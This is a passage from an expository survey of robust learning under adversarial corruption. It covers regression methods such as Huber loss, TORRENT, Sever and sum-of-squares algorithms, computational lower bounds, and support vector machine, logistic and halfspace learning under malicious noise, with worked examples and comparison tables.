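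The corruption rate must again stay below one half, but that limit disappears if the adversary must choose the corruptions without seeing the data. *Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression* (Suggala, Bhatia and colleagues, 2019) gives a method for this weaker adversary whose error tends to zero as the sample grows, even if the fraction of corrupted labels approaches 1. The method adjusts the threshold as it runs and uses randomness to escape bad fixed points, where ordinary hard thresholding would get stuck.

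TORRENT's guarantee is much weaker when the labels also contain ordinary noise. Bhatia and colleagues then bound the error only by a constant multiple of the noise level σ, and neither more data nor a lower corruption rate ε improves this bound. Robust gradient methods achieve error of order σ√ε on well-conditioned data.

TORRENT fails when the inputs are corrupted. It never discards the outlier at x = 100 because, as shown earlier, that outlier fits better than the clean points. With β = 1%, Λ/λ is 10,000/99, or about 101, but the convergence condition requires it to be below 0.41.

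### Filtering the inputs first

Huber's loss and TORRENT both fail on extreme inputs, but a learner can detect such inputs without looking at the labels. Pensia and colleagues therefore run the filter on the inputs alone and then apply a classical method to the remaining examples. In the data set with the outlier at x = 100, the average of x² is 101 instead of 1, so the filter removes the outlier. If the adversary moves the outlier to x = 1 to escape the filter, Huber's loss limits the effect of its label.

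The same argument holds in high dimensions. Suppose the filter has ensured that the average of (v·x)² over the data is at most U in every direction v. The outliers' contribution to the average Huber gradient along v is at most c times their share of the average of |v·x|. Cauchy–Schwarz bounds that contribution by

c√(εU),

whatever labels the adversary chose. If the remaining clean data also give the loss a curvature of at least L near w*, this contribution moves the minimum by at most order c√(εU)/L. The curvature comes from examples with residuals below c, so every large subset of the inputs has to retain a good share of the spread. Hypercontractivity guarantees this here too.

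Pensia and colleagues assume that the clean inputs have mean zero and a known covariance matrix, which the learner can rescale to the identity. Their algorithm first subtracts the examples in pairs, which makes the noise symmetric and at most doubles the corruption rate. It then filters the inputs and minimises Huber's loss. If the inputs have bounded k-th moments for some k ≥ 4, the part of the error due to corruption is of order cε^(1−1/k). As in mean estimation, a known covariance makes this improvement on √ε possible by allowing a tighter threshold. Outliers that pass this stricter test account for at most order √ε of the spread, so for these outliers U in the bound above shrinks to √ε. The algorithm needs on the order of d log d examples.

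If the covariance matrix is unknown but all variances lie between 1/2 and 2, the error returns to order c√ε. The theorem doesn't cover strongly correlated inputs, so it doesn't solve the conditioning problem. The learning algorithm also requires known upper bounds on the corruption rate and the hypercontractivity constant.

The threshold c should be of the same order as the typical size of the noise, which the learner may not know. When there is no adversary, Pensia and colleagues propose fitting half the sample by least absolute deviations and choosing c from the residuals on the other half. This is harder to justify with an adversary, because the corruption can make the two halves depend on each other.

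Filtering also extends TORRENT to corrupted inputs. If the noise has a bounded fourth moment, TORRENT with filtering has an error of order σε^(1/4), or 0.32σ at a corruption rate of 1%, ignoring constants. Pensia and colleagues do not know whether the gap between this error and that of Huber regression is real or comes from their analysis.

Filtering the inputs can delete useful clean points that filtering the gradients can keep. A clean point at x = 100, y = 100 has a gradient of zero at the true slope, so its gradient would not lead Sever to delete it there. A filter that uses only the inputs would delete this point, which is the most informative example in the data.

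### Noise that depends on the inputs

The guarantees above for data with ordinary noise all assume that the noise is independent of the inputs, except TORRENT's weak bound, which holds for any noise. In practice, errors are often larger for some inputs than for others. The variance of the gradient at w* along v is E[z²(v·x)²]. Without independence, this no longer factors into σ² times the variance of the inputs along v, and it can be much larger, or even infinite, if the largest errors occur at the largest inputs. Bounding the fourth moments of both the noise and the inputs keeps it finite. Adil and colleagues cite two analyses that allow dependent noise, for known and unknown covariance, in which the error still grows with the corruption rate only as √ε.

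Thinner tails help less when the noise depends on the inputs than when it is independent of them. Suppose the noise z and the inputs x both have bounded k-th moments. If they are independent, their product zx also has a bounded k-th moment, and deleting a fraction ε of the data can move its mean by order ε^(1−1/k). If they are dependent, Cauchy–Schwarz bounds only the moment of order k/2, and the mean can move by order ε^(1−2/k). For k = 4 and a corruption rate of 1%, the rate is about 0.03 with independent noise and 0.1 with dependent noise. *Robust Linear Regression* (2020) shows that the better rate also holds when the noise and the inputs are dependent but have "negatively correlated moments", which limits how often large errors and large inputs coincide. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but the number of examples it needs grows as a power of the dimension d, and that power increases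 with k.

Noise that depends on the input can bias Huber regression even on clean data. Suppose the input x is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the noise z is such that zx is 10 with probability 0.1 and −10/9 otherwise. Since zx has mean zero, least squares finds the correct slope, given enough data. Huber's loss with c = 1 counts the rare large errors as 1 instead of 10, so they no longer balance the frequent small ones, and the fitted slope is too low by 1. Subtracting examples in pairs does not correct this, because the resulting noise is symmetric overall but not for each value of the input.

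Only one of Pensia and colleagues' results allows such noise, the one for least absolute deviations after filtering. Its error bound is a constant multiple of the average of |z|, which does not shrink as the sample grows or the corruption rate falls. In this example that average is 2, and the fitted slope is too low by 1.11.

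## How accurate can robust regression be, and at what cost?

Robust gradient descent and Sever tolerate corruption rates only up to about 1/κ², but this limit is not inherent to linear regression. With unlimited computing time and Gaussian inputs, a learner can reach an error of order σε, where σ is the standard deviation of the label noise, however strongly the inputs are correlated. The known efficient algorithms either need many more examples to come close to that error or have a larger error that grows with κ.

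Error here means prediction error, the root-mean-square difference on clean inputs between the fitted model's predictions and those of the true parameters w*. If u = w − w* and Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, the prediction error is

P = √(uᵀΣu).

An error of 0.1σ raises the expected squared error on a new clean example by 1%, from σ² to 1.01σ². Changing an input's units changes the distance between w and w* but not P.

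### The best possible error

*Robust Regression via Multivariate Regression Depth* (Chao Gao, 2020) showed that about d/ε² examples are enough for an error of order σε, the best any method can achieve. The estimator applies the idea of the Tukey median to gradients. Each hyperplane through zero divides the per-example gradients at parameters w into two sides, and the regression depth of w is the smallest share found on either side of any such hyperplane. At w* the residuals are pure noise, equally likely to be positive or negative, so about half of the clean gradients lie on each side of every hyperplane. Outliers can change these shares only by about ε. The estimator returns the w with the greatest depth. Rescaling the inputs does not change any depth, so κ has no effect, but finding the deepest w takes exponential time.

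*Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression* (Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart, 2018) gives a polynomial-time method that comes within a logarithmic factor of this error. The method needs about d²/ε² examples. With 100 inputs and a corruption rate of 1%, that is 100 million examples instead of one million, ignoring constants. If the learner knows the covariance of the inputs, d/ε² examples are again enough, so the extra factor of d comes from not knowing it.

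Two other polynomial-time methods, from *Efficient Algorithms for Outlier-Robust Regression* (Klivans, Kothari and Meka, 2018) and *Robust Linear Regression* (Ainesh Bakshi and Adarsh Prasad), also use about d² examples. The remaining methods in the table below are much faster. They include a version of robust gradient descent from *Optimal Robust Linear Regression in Nearly Linear Time* (Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2020). Most of the entries come from a comparison by Adil and colleagues for Gaussian inputs of unknown covariance and Gaussian noise. The entries omit constants, and the sample and time columns also omit logarithmic factors. The number of samples is n.

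| Method | Samples | Time | Error | Corruption rate must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chao Gao | d/ε² | exponential | σε | a constant |
| Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart | d²/ε² | polynomial | σε log(1/ε) | a constant |
| Klivans, Kothari and Meka | d²/ε² | polynomial | σ√ε | a constant |
| Bakshi and Prasad | d²/ε² | polynomial | σε^(3/4) | a constant |
| Cherapanamjeri and colleagues | d/ε | ndκ/ε⁶ | σκ√ε | 1/κ² |
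| Jambulapati and colleagues, fewer samples | d/ε | nd√κ | σκ√ε | 1/κ² |
| Jambulapati and colleagues, smaller error | d²/ε³ + d/ε⁴ | nd√κ/ε | σ√(εκ) | 1/κ |
| Adil and colleagues | d/ε⁴ | nd√κ/ε | σ√(εκ) | 1/κ |

For the fast methods, the error bound reaches the order of σ when the corruption rate reaches its limit. The slower methods have no such dependence on κ.

### Sum-of-squares methods

Klivans, Kothari and Meka start from an exhaustive search that fits least squares to every subset of (1 − ε)n examples and keeps the fit with the lowest loss. The search would fail if a line that is badly wrong on clean data had a low loss on some subset containing outliers. They prove that this cannot happen when the clean inputs are hypercontractive, meaning that their fourth moments are not too large relative to their variances. However, there are too many subsets for the search to be practical.

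We can write the search as a system of polynomial equations. Each example has an unknown sᵢ, equal to 1 if the example is in the subset and 0 otherwise. The equation sᵢ² = sᵢ allows only these two values, Σsᵢ = (1 − ε)n fixes the size of the subset, and the loss to minimise is a polynomial in the sᵢ and w. Solving such systems exactly is NP-hard in general.

The sum-of-squares method solves an easier problem. It looks for candidate values for the averages of sᵢ, sᵢsⱼ and all other products of the unknowns, up to a fixed degree, over some collection of solutions. These values must be consistent with the equations and give every squared polynomial a non-negative average. Finding them is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem solvable in polynomial time.

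The resulting numbers satisfy every inequality that has a low-degree proof using only the equations and the fact that squares are non-negative, even though they may not be the averages of any actual solutions. For example, 2ab ≤ a² + b² has such a proof because the right side minus the left is (a − b)². If such a proof shows that every solution has w close to w*, then the computed average of w must also be close to w*, and the learner can return that average.

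For regression, hypercontractivity itself needs such a proof. The expression

C (E[(v·x)²])² − E[(v·x)⁴]

must be a sum of squared polynomials in the direction v. For Gaussian inputs and C = 3 it is exactly zero. A sample comes close to this in all directions only if it contains about d² examples, so these methods need at least that many.

Klivans, Kothari and Meka obtain an error of order σ√ε, which is 0.1σ at a corruption rate of 1%, ignoring constants. Bakshi and Prasad reduce this to about 0.03σ by adding the requirement that the average gradient over the chosen subset be zero at w. The clean examples' average gradient is also nearly zero at w*. The chosen subset and the clean data share all but about a 2ε fraction of their examples, so in each set the gradients of the shared examples must nearly cancel those of the few others.

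The shared examples' gradients at w and w* differ along the direction u = w − w* by the average of (x·u)² over those examples, which is about P². Bounded fourth moments limit the contribution of the other examples to order ε^(3/4)σP when ε is small. Therefore P² is at most of order ε^(3/4)σP, and P is at most of order ε^(3/4)σ. This bound does not depend on the condition number because the spread of the inputs along u affects both sides of the inequality for P².

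These methods run in polynomial time but are impractical. With a thousand unknowns, the semidefinite program has to assign values to about 42 billion products of degree four or less.

### Measuring error in the inputs' own geometry

According to Adil and colleagues, this argument inspired the analysis with which Jambulapati and colleagues raised the limit on the corruption rate from 1/κ² to 1/κ. Scale the inputs so that their largest variance is 1 and their smallest is 1/κ. By hypercontractivity, the clean gradients at w have a standard deviation of at most order P + σ in every direction. By the same argument as for Sever, the true gradient Σu at the trained model then has length at most of order √ε(P + σ). But the length of Σu is also at least P/√κ, because the inputs have variance at least 1/κ in every direction. So for some constant c,

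P/√κ ≤ c√ε(P + σ).

If c√(εκ) is at most 1/2, rearranging gives P ≤ 2cσ√(εκ). One inequality thus provides both the error bound and the limit on ε.

The 1/κ² limit came from pairing the largest possible spread of the gradients with the smallest possible true gradient, and using P on both sides avoids this mismatch. At κ = 10 and a corruption rate of 0.1%, the error bound falls from 0.32σ to 0.1σ, ignoring constants.

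### The same algorithm with fewer samples

Jambulapati and colleagues' variant of Sever has the smaller error. They could prove its guarantee only with a number of examples that grows as d², and asked whether a smaller error requires more examples. Adil and colleagues show that it does not when the inputs are Gaussian. They prove that about d/ε⁴ examples are enough for the same algorithm if the noise is independent of the inputs and has a bounded fourth moment.

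The proof must show that for every u, some group of clean examples has gradients with limited spread. The group can depend on u but must contain at least a fraction 1 − ε² of the sample. Adil and colleagues scale u so that P = 1 and keep the examples that are not too long and have (x·u)² at most 20/ε. To show that these groups are large enough for all u at once, they need the sample's tail probabilities to be accurate to within about ε². The error is of order √(d/n), so n must be of order d/ε⁴.

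They must then bound the spread of the gradients in each group. The proof checks a fine grid of directions u. The number of grid points is exponential in d, so the probability of failure at each one must be exponentially small in d. Jambulapati and colleagues' argument covers all hypercontractive inputs, but it gives a failure probability of about e^(−n/d), which is small enough only if n is at least of order d². For Gaussian inputs, x·u is independent of the projection of x onto any direction uncorrelated with it. Adil and colleagues use this to split the average they need into simpler sums, whose failure probability falls exponentially in n instead of n/d.

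How much this reduces the number of examples needed depends on the number of inputs. At a corruption rate of 1%, and ignoring constants, the requirement for 100 inputs falls from about 20 billion examples to 10 billion. For 10,000 inputs it falls by a factor of about 100, to 1 trillion, which is as many as the slower polynomial-time methods need. With fewer than 10,000 inputs, the only advantage over the slower methods is a shorter running time.

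### Estimating the covariance first

A learner with enough examples can avoid the dependence on the condition number κ. It uses half of them to find a matrix Σ̂ that gives the variance of the inputs in every direction to within 10%. Multiplying the remaining inputs by Σ̂^(−1/2) makes their variance in every direction between 0.91 and 1.11, so their condition number is at most 1.22, regardless of κ. The learner then runs a fast robust regression algorithm on the transformed data and converts the parameters back. The error is of order σ√ε, and the corruption rate only has to be below a constant.

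Estimating the covariance takes the most examples. The estimate has to be accurate even in directions where the clean inputs barely vary, and a few outliers can hide such a direction by adding the missing variance. Efficient methods used to need about d² examples. Adil and colleagues report that Diakonikolas, Hopkins, Pensia and Tiegel (2025) reduced this to roughly ε²d² + d, apart from an arbitrarily small increase in the powers of d. With d = 10⁶ inputs and a corruption rate ε of 1%, that is about 10⁸ examples instead of 10¹². The same work gives evidence that no efficient method can succeed with far fewer than ε²d² examples.

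### Hiding a direction

An adversary can attack regression itself with outliers that supply missing variance. In a construction by Adil and colleagues, the clean inputs have variance 1 in every direction except one, v, where the variance is 1/κ, and w* points along v. If κ = 200, the clean variance along v is 0.005. At a corruption rate of 1%, the adversary can bring the overall variance along v to 1 by giving the outliers a variance of 99.5 in that direction. The adversary also gives the outliers the opposite correlation between x·v and the label, chosen to make the overall covariance between inputs and labels zero.

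The corrupted data now have the same first three moments as data with standard Gaussian inputs and labels independent of them. With unlimited data, least squares returns w = 0, and a filter that checks the variance of the inputs removes nothing. The attack is detectable in the fourth moment, since (x·v)⁴ averages about 297 instead of the standard Gaussian's 3. But the learner does not know v, and v is hard to find in high dimensions.

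If the labels have almost no noise, the attack requires εκ to be at least 1 − ε. At κ = 50, the outliers would need a correlation of −1.4 with the labels to cancel the clean covariance, which is impossible.

### What the lower bounds rule out

Proving that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve these problems would require proving that P is not equal to NP, so researchers prove lower bounds for restricted classes of algorithms.

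In the Statistical Query model, the learner asks for the average of a bounded function of an example, rather than seeing individual examples. The answer can be wrong by up to a tolerance τ. Estimating an average this accurately from data takes about 1/τ² examples, so a proof that the learner needs a small τ suggests that it needs many examples. Gradient descent and filtering can both work with approximate averages.

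Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart proved that even when κ is bounded, an algorithm of this type cannot achieve an error of smaller order than √ε without making either exponentially many queries or a query that takes about d² examples to answer. Adil and colleagues extended the result to larger κ, showing that when εκ is below a constant, an error of smaller order than √(εκ) also requires one or the other. Their own algorithm achieves an error of order √(εκ), so a more accurate method with a similar running time would probably need many more samples.

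Both results concern very high dimensions. The 2026 bound on the number of examples is d² divided by √κ and by a factor that grows exponentially with 1/ε. If the constant in the exponent is 1 and the corruption rate is 1%, this factor is about 10⁴³, far larger than d² for any real data set. The bound is meaningful only when ε is at least of order 1/log d.

The low-degree framework considers tests that compute a polynomial of the whole data set, with a degree no larger than a power of log n. A test succeeds if its average value on one kind of data differs from its average on the other by much more than its standard deviation. Adil and colleagues prove that no such test can distinguish their hidden-direction data from data with unrelated inputs and labels unless the number of examples is at least about

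min(dε²κ², ε²d²),

up to logarithmic factors. An accurate regression method would provide a test. The learner could fit w on half of the data and use the other half to check for unusual fourth moments involving the direction of w. So if the two kinds of data are hard to tell apart, regression with an error below a tenth of the signal is hard too. (The signal is the root-mean-square size of w*·x.)

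This is the first formal evidence that the restriction on εκ is more than a weakness of existing proofs. With a million inputs, a corruption rate of 1% and κ = 1,000, the bound is 10⁸ examples, or 100 per input. With 100 inputs and the same corruption rate, it is at most one example, so it rules out nothing. For κ below √d, nobody knows of an efficient algorithm that achieves a useful error with about dε²κ² examples when εκ is large. Adil and colleagues leave this open.

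Neither framework covers every efficient algorithm. For example, Gaussian elimination can efficiently find the bits whose parity determines a string's label from error-free examples, while statistical query algorithms need exponentially many queries. The low-degree framework relies on a conjecture that if low-degree polynomials fail, every polynomial-time algorithm fails. In 2025, Buhai, Hsieh, Jain and Kothari found a counterexample to a version of this conjecture. Adil and colleagues still regard the method as useful initial evidence. The two frameworks are closely related, so agreement between them is weaker support than two independent results would be.

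### Clean inputs and corrupted labels

Knowing that the inputs are clean can improve the best possible error, but probably not for efficient algorithms. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, study standard Gaussian inputs where each label is corrupted independently with probability ε. The corrupted label can depend on the input. They prove that the best possible error is of order

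σ(√(d/n) + ε/√log(nε²/d + e)),

where e is the base of the natural logarithm. If outliers can have corrupted inputs too, the second term is σε, which no amount of data reduces. With clean inputs, the error tends to zero as n/d grows, even if ε stays fixed.

With one input, the learner obtains this rate by discarding examples with small inputs and fitting the rest by least absolute deviations, because a given label error changes the slope less when the input is large. With a million examples and a corruption rate of 10%, the formula sets the cutoff at about 2.1 standard deviations in either direction, which keeps 3% of the data. This reduces the error due to corruption by a factor of about 3, ignoring constants. Reducing it by a factor of 10 would take about 10⁴⁵ examples.

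This reverses the usual advice to distrust extreme inputs, but it holds only if the adversary cannot choose which labels to corrupt. If the adversary can pick any εn of them, it can target the labels of the extreme inputs, and Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues show that the best possible error is again of order σε.

In high dimensions, Gaussian inputs all have nearly the same length, so the learner must look for examples that are extreme in particular directions. The optimal estimator searches over all directions, which is infeasible. Any Statistical Query algorithm with an error of smaller order than σε needs exponentially many queries or an exponentially small tolerance, and a similar bound applies to low-degree polynomial algorithms. Ordinary convex methods achieve the σε rate in this setting.

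### Unequal corruption rates

Data sets often combine sources of different quality, such as hospitals with different record-keeping. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, assume that example i is corrupted with a known probability λᵢ. The learner chooses a threshold t, discards every example with λᵢ above t, and treats the rest as if they all had corruption rate t. For Gaussian inputs and fixed noise, the squared prediction error is at most of order

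min over t of (d/N(t) + t²),

where N(t) is the number of examples kept. This holds when the expression is below a constant.

Suppose each example has 10 inputs, and 100,000 examples have a corruption rate of 1% while another 900,000 have a rate of 20%. Keeping all the examples gives a bound of about 0.04, while keeping only the cleaner ones gives 0.0002, so the learner does better by discarding 90% of the data. It needs to know the corruption rates only to within a constant factor.

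Chaudhuri and colleagues also prove that no estimator can improve this bound by more than a factor of order √d. For mean estimation with bounded data, their upper and lower bounds match, so the discarded examples could not have improved the rate. Whether they could improve it for high-dimensional regression is an open question. The researchers suggest that giving noisier examples a smaller weight, instead of discarding them, might reduce the error.

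### Data from a dynamical system

The guarantees so far assume that clean examples are independent, which is false for measurements of one system over time. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi (2026), in *RobustLDS*, study a system whose state is a vector of d numbers and follows

x_{t+1} = A*x_t + noise.

The learner observes a single run of T steps and estimates the matrix A*. Each state is the label for one step and the input for the next, so changing one state can corrupt two examples.

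One of their methods chooses which states to keep and fits least squares only to consecutive pairs in which both are kept. It alternates between fitting the matrix and updating the choice, with no guarantee that it converges to the right answer from an arbitrary starting point. They prove an error bound for a different estimator, which adds an unknown correction to each step and penalises the total size of the corrections. If A* has k non-zero entries, the error is of order

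√(k/T) + √(dε),

up to logarithmic factors. It is measured by the square root of the sum of squared errors over all entries of the matrix. Since A* has d rows, each of which is a separate regression, the second term corresponds to an error of about √ε per row.

The theorem requires a strictly stable system, in which the effect of past noise dies away. It also requires a weaker adversary than strong contamination allows, one that chooses when to corrupt states without seeing the data, although the false values can depend on the clean states. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi believe their rate is close to optimal for estimating the matrix and the corruptions together, but not for estimating the matrix alone.

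## What do support vector machines and logistic regression require?

Bounded second moments are enough for support vector machines and logistic regression, because their losses rise at most linearly and so an example's gradient is never longer than its input. Least-squares regression needed bounded fourth moments because an example's gradient can grow with the square of its input. However, the guarantee for support vector machines and logistic regression is weaker than the one for least-squares regression, and it concerns the loss, which can be a poor measure of how many examples a classifier gets wrong.

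### Gradients no longer than the input

A linear classifier predicts the label y, which is 1 or −1, by the sign of w·x. Its hinge loss on an example is max(0, 1 − y(w·x)). An example on the wrong side of the boundary, or on the right side but inside the margin, has y(w·x) below 1. The gradient is therefore

∇ℓ = −yx if y(w·x) < 1, and 0 if y(w·x) > 1.

The loss has a kink where y(w·x) = 1. Any vector between −yx and 0 can serve as the gradient there and is called a subgradient.

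For any direction v, (v·∇ℓ)² is at most (v·x)². So if the clean inputs satisfy E[(v·x)²] ≤ 1 for every unit vector v, the clean gradients have variance at most 1 in every direction. This holds at every w, because w affects only which examples have a non-zero gradient.

The logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−y(w·x))), and its gradient is

∇ℓ = −yx / (1 + e^(y(w·x))).

The input is again multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. Its absolute value is close to 1 for a badly misclassified example, 1/2 for one on the boundary, and close to 0 for one far on the correct side. The same bound on the variance follows.

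In the earlier case, where the input is 10 or −10 in one example in a hundred and zero in the rest, an adversary who removed the rare examples could cause an unlimited error under squared loss. Under hinge loss, the adversary can still remove them, but if w has length at most r, the loss on each is at most 1 + 10r, so together they add at most 0.01 + 0.1r to the average loss. In general, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, any fraction ε of the clean data contributes at most ε + r√ε.

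Sever requires a single subset of the data that is good for every parameter vector w. For the hinge and logistic losses, Diakonikolas and colleagues need to check only one matrix, the average of xxᵀ. They show that, over the unaltered examples whose inputs x have length at most 80√(d/ε), the average of (v·x)² is at most 2 for every unit vector v.

Sever's general theorem also requires the average gradient over the good subset to be close to the population's at every w. This is awkward to prove for the hinge loss, whose gradient jumps when an example crosses the margin. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore require the gradients to be close only at the best parameters w*. At other values of w, they require the average losses to match to within order (1 + r)√ε. The loss changes gradually with w, so checking this condition on a fine grid of parameters is enough.

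### How the ε^(1/4) guarantee arises

Suppose the learner considers only parameter vectors w of length at most r. Sever stops at a w where the average gradient over the good subset has length at most of order √ε. By the earlier argument for convex losses, no other permitted w can lower the subset's average loss by more than order r√ε. Passing from the subset to the population adds an error of the same order, so the population hinge loss of Sever's w is within order r√ε of the best that any permitted w can achieve.

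The best classifier overall may need a longer w. The length of w sets the width of the margin, because an example has zero hinge loss only if it lies at least 1/‖w‖ from the boundary on the correct side. Shrinking w* to length r, without changing its direction, leaves every prediction unchanged but widens the margin to 1/r. Correctly classified examples still outside the margin keep a loss of zero, and misclassified examples have a lower loss. Only correctly classified examples within 1/r of the boundary can have a higher loss, and it rises by at most 1.

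The cost of the shrinkage thus depends on how much clean data lies close to the boundary. Diakonikolas and colleagues assume anti-concentration, which means that at most order δ of the clean data lies within distance δ of any hyperplane. (They need this only at one distance, δ = ε^(1/4).) For standard Gaussian inputs, for example, the share is about 0.8δ when δ is small. The shrinkage then costs at most order 1/r, and the total excess loss is of order

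1/r + r√ε.

A larger r lets the classifier have a narrower margin but gives the adversary more influence. The sum is smallest at r = ε^(−1/4), where both terms equal ε^(1/4). With about d log(d/ε)/ε examples, Sever therefore has at least a 9/10 probability of returning a classifier whose hinge loss is within order ε^(1/4) of the best possible.

Ignoring constants, this is 0.32 at a corruption rate of 1% and 0.1 at 0.01%. For comparison, w = 0 has a hinge loss of 1 on any data set. The error rate cannot exceed the average hinge loss, so the bound also limits the error rate. Even if some classifier has zero hinge loss on clean data, the theorem allows Sever to misclassify up to 32% of clean examples when 1% of the data is corrupted, while random guessing misclassifies 50%. A bound of 1% would require a corruption rate of one in 100 million. With unlimited computing time, the search described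 earlier guarantees an error rate of at most 2% when 1% of the data is corrupted and some classifier has zero hinge loss on clean data.

Anti-concentration also excludes many ordinary data sets. If the inputs are word counts, most documents do not contain a given word, so most of the data lies exactly on the hyperplane where that word's count is zero. The proof uses the condition only for the boundary of w*, so the restriction is less severe than it looks.

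A margin assumption can replace the anti-concentration assumption. If some good classifier has length at most R, the learner can set r = R and skip the shrinkage, and the excess loss is of order R√ε, where ε is the corruption rate. For example, R = 2 corresponds to a margin of 0.5 on inputs with second moment at most 1. At a corruption rate of 1%, R√ε is then 0.2.

Support vector machines usually add a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss instead of strictly limiting the length of w. The penalty makes the objective strongly convex, which reduces the error from corruption to order ε/λ when there is plenty of data. But the penalty itself can add as much as λR²/2 to the error. The best choice, λ = √ε/R, brings the total back to order R√ε.

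### The logistic version

Logistic loss is never exactly zero, so shrinking w* raises the loss slightly even for correctly classified examples far from the boundary. An example on the correct side with |w·x| = t has a loss just under e^(−t), which falls below ε only once t exceeds log(1/ε). Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore count every example within about log(1/ε)/r of the boundary as affected. Balancing this against r√ε gives an excess loss of order

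ε^(1/4)√log(1/ε).

Ignoring constants, the bound is 0.68 at a corruption rate of 1%, which is almost the same as the logistic loss that w = 0 achieves (log 2, or about 0.69). At a corruption rate of 0.01%, the bound is 0.30.

The extra factor appears avoidable. One can divide the examples near the boundary into slices of thickness 1/r. Anti-concentration implies that each slice contains at most order 1/r of the data. The slices' contributions then shrink by a factor of e from one to the next and add up to order 1/r. The bound would then be of order ε^(1/4), as for hinge loss.

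### Low loss and few errors

Although a classifier with a low hinge loss makes few errors, a classifier can have a high hinge loss and still make no errors. Suppose each example has a single feature, equal to 0.01 in one class and −0.01 in the other. Any positive weight w classifies every example correctly, but the hinge loss doesn't reach zero until w = 100. At a corruption rate of 1%, the length of w is limited to 3.2, where the loss is still 0.97.

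More seriously, minimising the hinge loss can select the worse of two classifiers. Take 99 clean points with x equal to 1 or −1 and y = x, and add an outlier at x = 100 with label −1. For w between −0.01 and 1, the total hinge loss is

99(1 − w) + (1 + 100w) = 100 + w.

The average loss is lowest at w = −0.01, where it is 0.9999 and the classifier gets all 99 clean points wrong. At w = 1 the classifier gets them all right, but the outlier's loss of 101 raises the average to 1.01, about 1% higher.

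This example also shows a problem with applying Sever to the hinge loss. At w = −0.01 the outlier lies exactly on the margin, where Diakonikolas and colleagues set the gradient to zero. Every clean point has a gradient of −1, so the gradients hardly vary and the filter removes nothing. The theorem does not cover this case, because the average gradient under their convention is −0.99, far from zero. The learner can avoid the problem by choosing the outlier's subgradient so that all the gradients sum to zero, which gives the outlier a gradient of 99. The average score then rises from about 0.01 to 99, and Sever detects the outlier. Solvers for support vector machines usually compute the multipliers needed for this choice anyway.

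Minimising hinge loss can give a suboptimal classifier even when the inputs are clean and the label errors are random. *Efficient Learning of Linear Separators under Bounded Noise* (Awasthi, Balcan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2015) studies labels that are flipped with a probability that may vary with the input but never exceeds a fixed bound. For any nonzero bound and any hinge width, the paper constructs data distributions on which minimising the hinge loss leaves an error rate above the best possible by a constant amount, which more data does not reduce to zero.

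Minimising the number of errors directly would avoid the mismatch, but it is computationally hard. If an adversary can choose which labels to flip, probably no efficient algorithm can find a linear classifier whose error rate is within a constant factor of the best, unless the data satisfy further conditions. Researchers who study halfspace learning look for such conditions.

### Halfspaces under malicious noise

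A halfspace is the set of points on one side of a hyperplane. In this research, some halfspace classifies every clean example correctly, so a clean label y is always the sign of w*·x. The standard model of corruption is malicious noise, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985 and Michael Kearns and Ming Li developed. Each example is clean with probability 1 − ε. Otherwise an adversary chooses both the input and the label, knowing the examples drawn so far and the state of the algorithm. Malicious noise is slightly stronger than Huber contamination, where the outliers come from one fixed distribution.

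Without assumptions about the inputs, the highest corruption rate ε at which a learner can reach a target error rate β on clean data is β/(1 + β). Suppose two halfspaces disagree only on a group of inputs that makes up a fraction β of the clean data. This group supplies a share (1 − ε)β of the training examples. An adversary who adds copies of its inputs with the opposite label can match this share once ε reaches (1 − ε)β, and the learner then cannot tell which labels are correct. At a corruption rate of 1%, no learner can guarantee an error rate below 1.01%.

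Kearns and Li also gave an efficient algorithm, but it tolerates only a corruption rate of order β/d. Jie Shen's *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (2021) notes that it remained unsettled for decades whether efficient algorithms could reach the optimal rate.

Klivans, Long and Servedio (2009), in *Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, replaced the factor of d with a logarithm by assuming more about the inputs, which must be either uniform on a ball or isotropic and log-concave. Inputs are isotropic if they have mean zero and variance 1 in every direction. A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density is concave, as it is for the Gaussian, exponential and logistic distributions.

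*The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise* (Awasthi, Balcan and Long, 2013) achieves error of the optimal order β for isotropic log-concave inputs. In each round, its algorithm keeps the examples in a band around the current boundary, lowers the weights of those that make the variance too large, minimises the hinge loss over nearby boundaries, and then narrows the band. Narrowing the band keeps the hinge loss relevant to classification because the algorithm never has to fit examples far from the boundary, where errors add a lot to the loss but are uninformative.

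Another line of work makes no assumption about the distribution but requires a margin. All points have length at most 1, and every clean point lies at least γ from the true boundary. Minimising plain hinge loss then achieves an error rate of β on clean data if the corruption rate ε is at most of order βγ. The true classifier w*, scaled to length 1/γ, has zero loss on clean data and a loss of at most 1 + 1/γ on each outlier, so its average loss is at most ε(1 + 1/γ). The minimiser over parameters of length at most 1/γ has no higher average loss, so its error rate on clean data is at most ε(1 + 1/γ)/(1 − ε). With γ = 0.1 and a corruption rate of 1%, this bound is about 11%.

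*Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise* (Long and Servedio, 2011) proves that no method that minimises a convex substitute for the error rate can improve on order βγ under these assumptions. The paper's algorithm, which does not minimise such a substitute, improves on this order by a factor of √log(1/γ), or about 2.1 at γ = 0.01.

The table gives the tolerated corruption rates without constants. The results in the last two rows rely on both a margin and assumptions about the distribution, and they come from the hinge loss analyses described below.

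| Work | Clean inputs | Margin γ | Corruption rate tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Li | any | none | β/d |
| Klivans and colleagues | uniform on a ball | none | β²/log(d/β) |
| Klivans and colleagues | isotropic log-concave | none | β³/log²(d/β) |
| Awasthi, Balcan and Long | isotropic log-concave | none | β |
| Long and Servedio | any | any γ below 1/7 | βγ√log(1/γ) |
| Kunal Talwar | mixture of log-concave clusters | at least log(1/β)/√d | γ |
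| Jie Shen | mixture of log-concave clusters | at least log(1/β)/√d | a constant |

### When plain hinge loss is already robust

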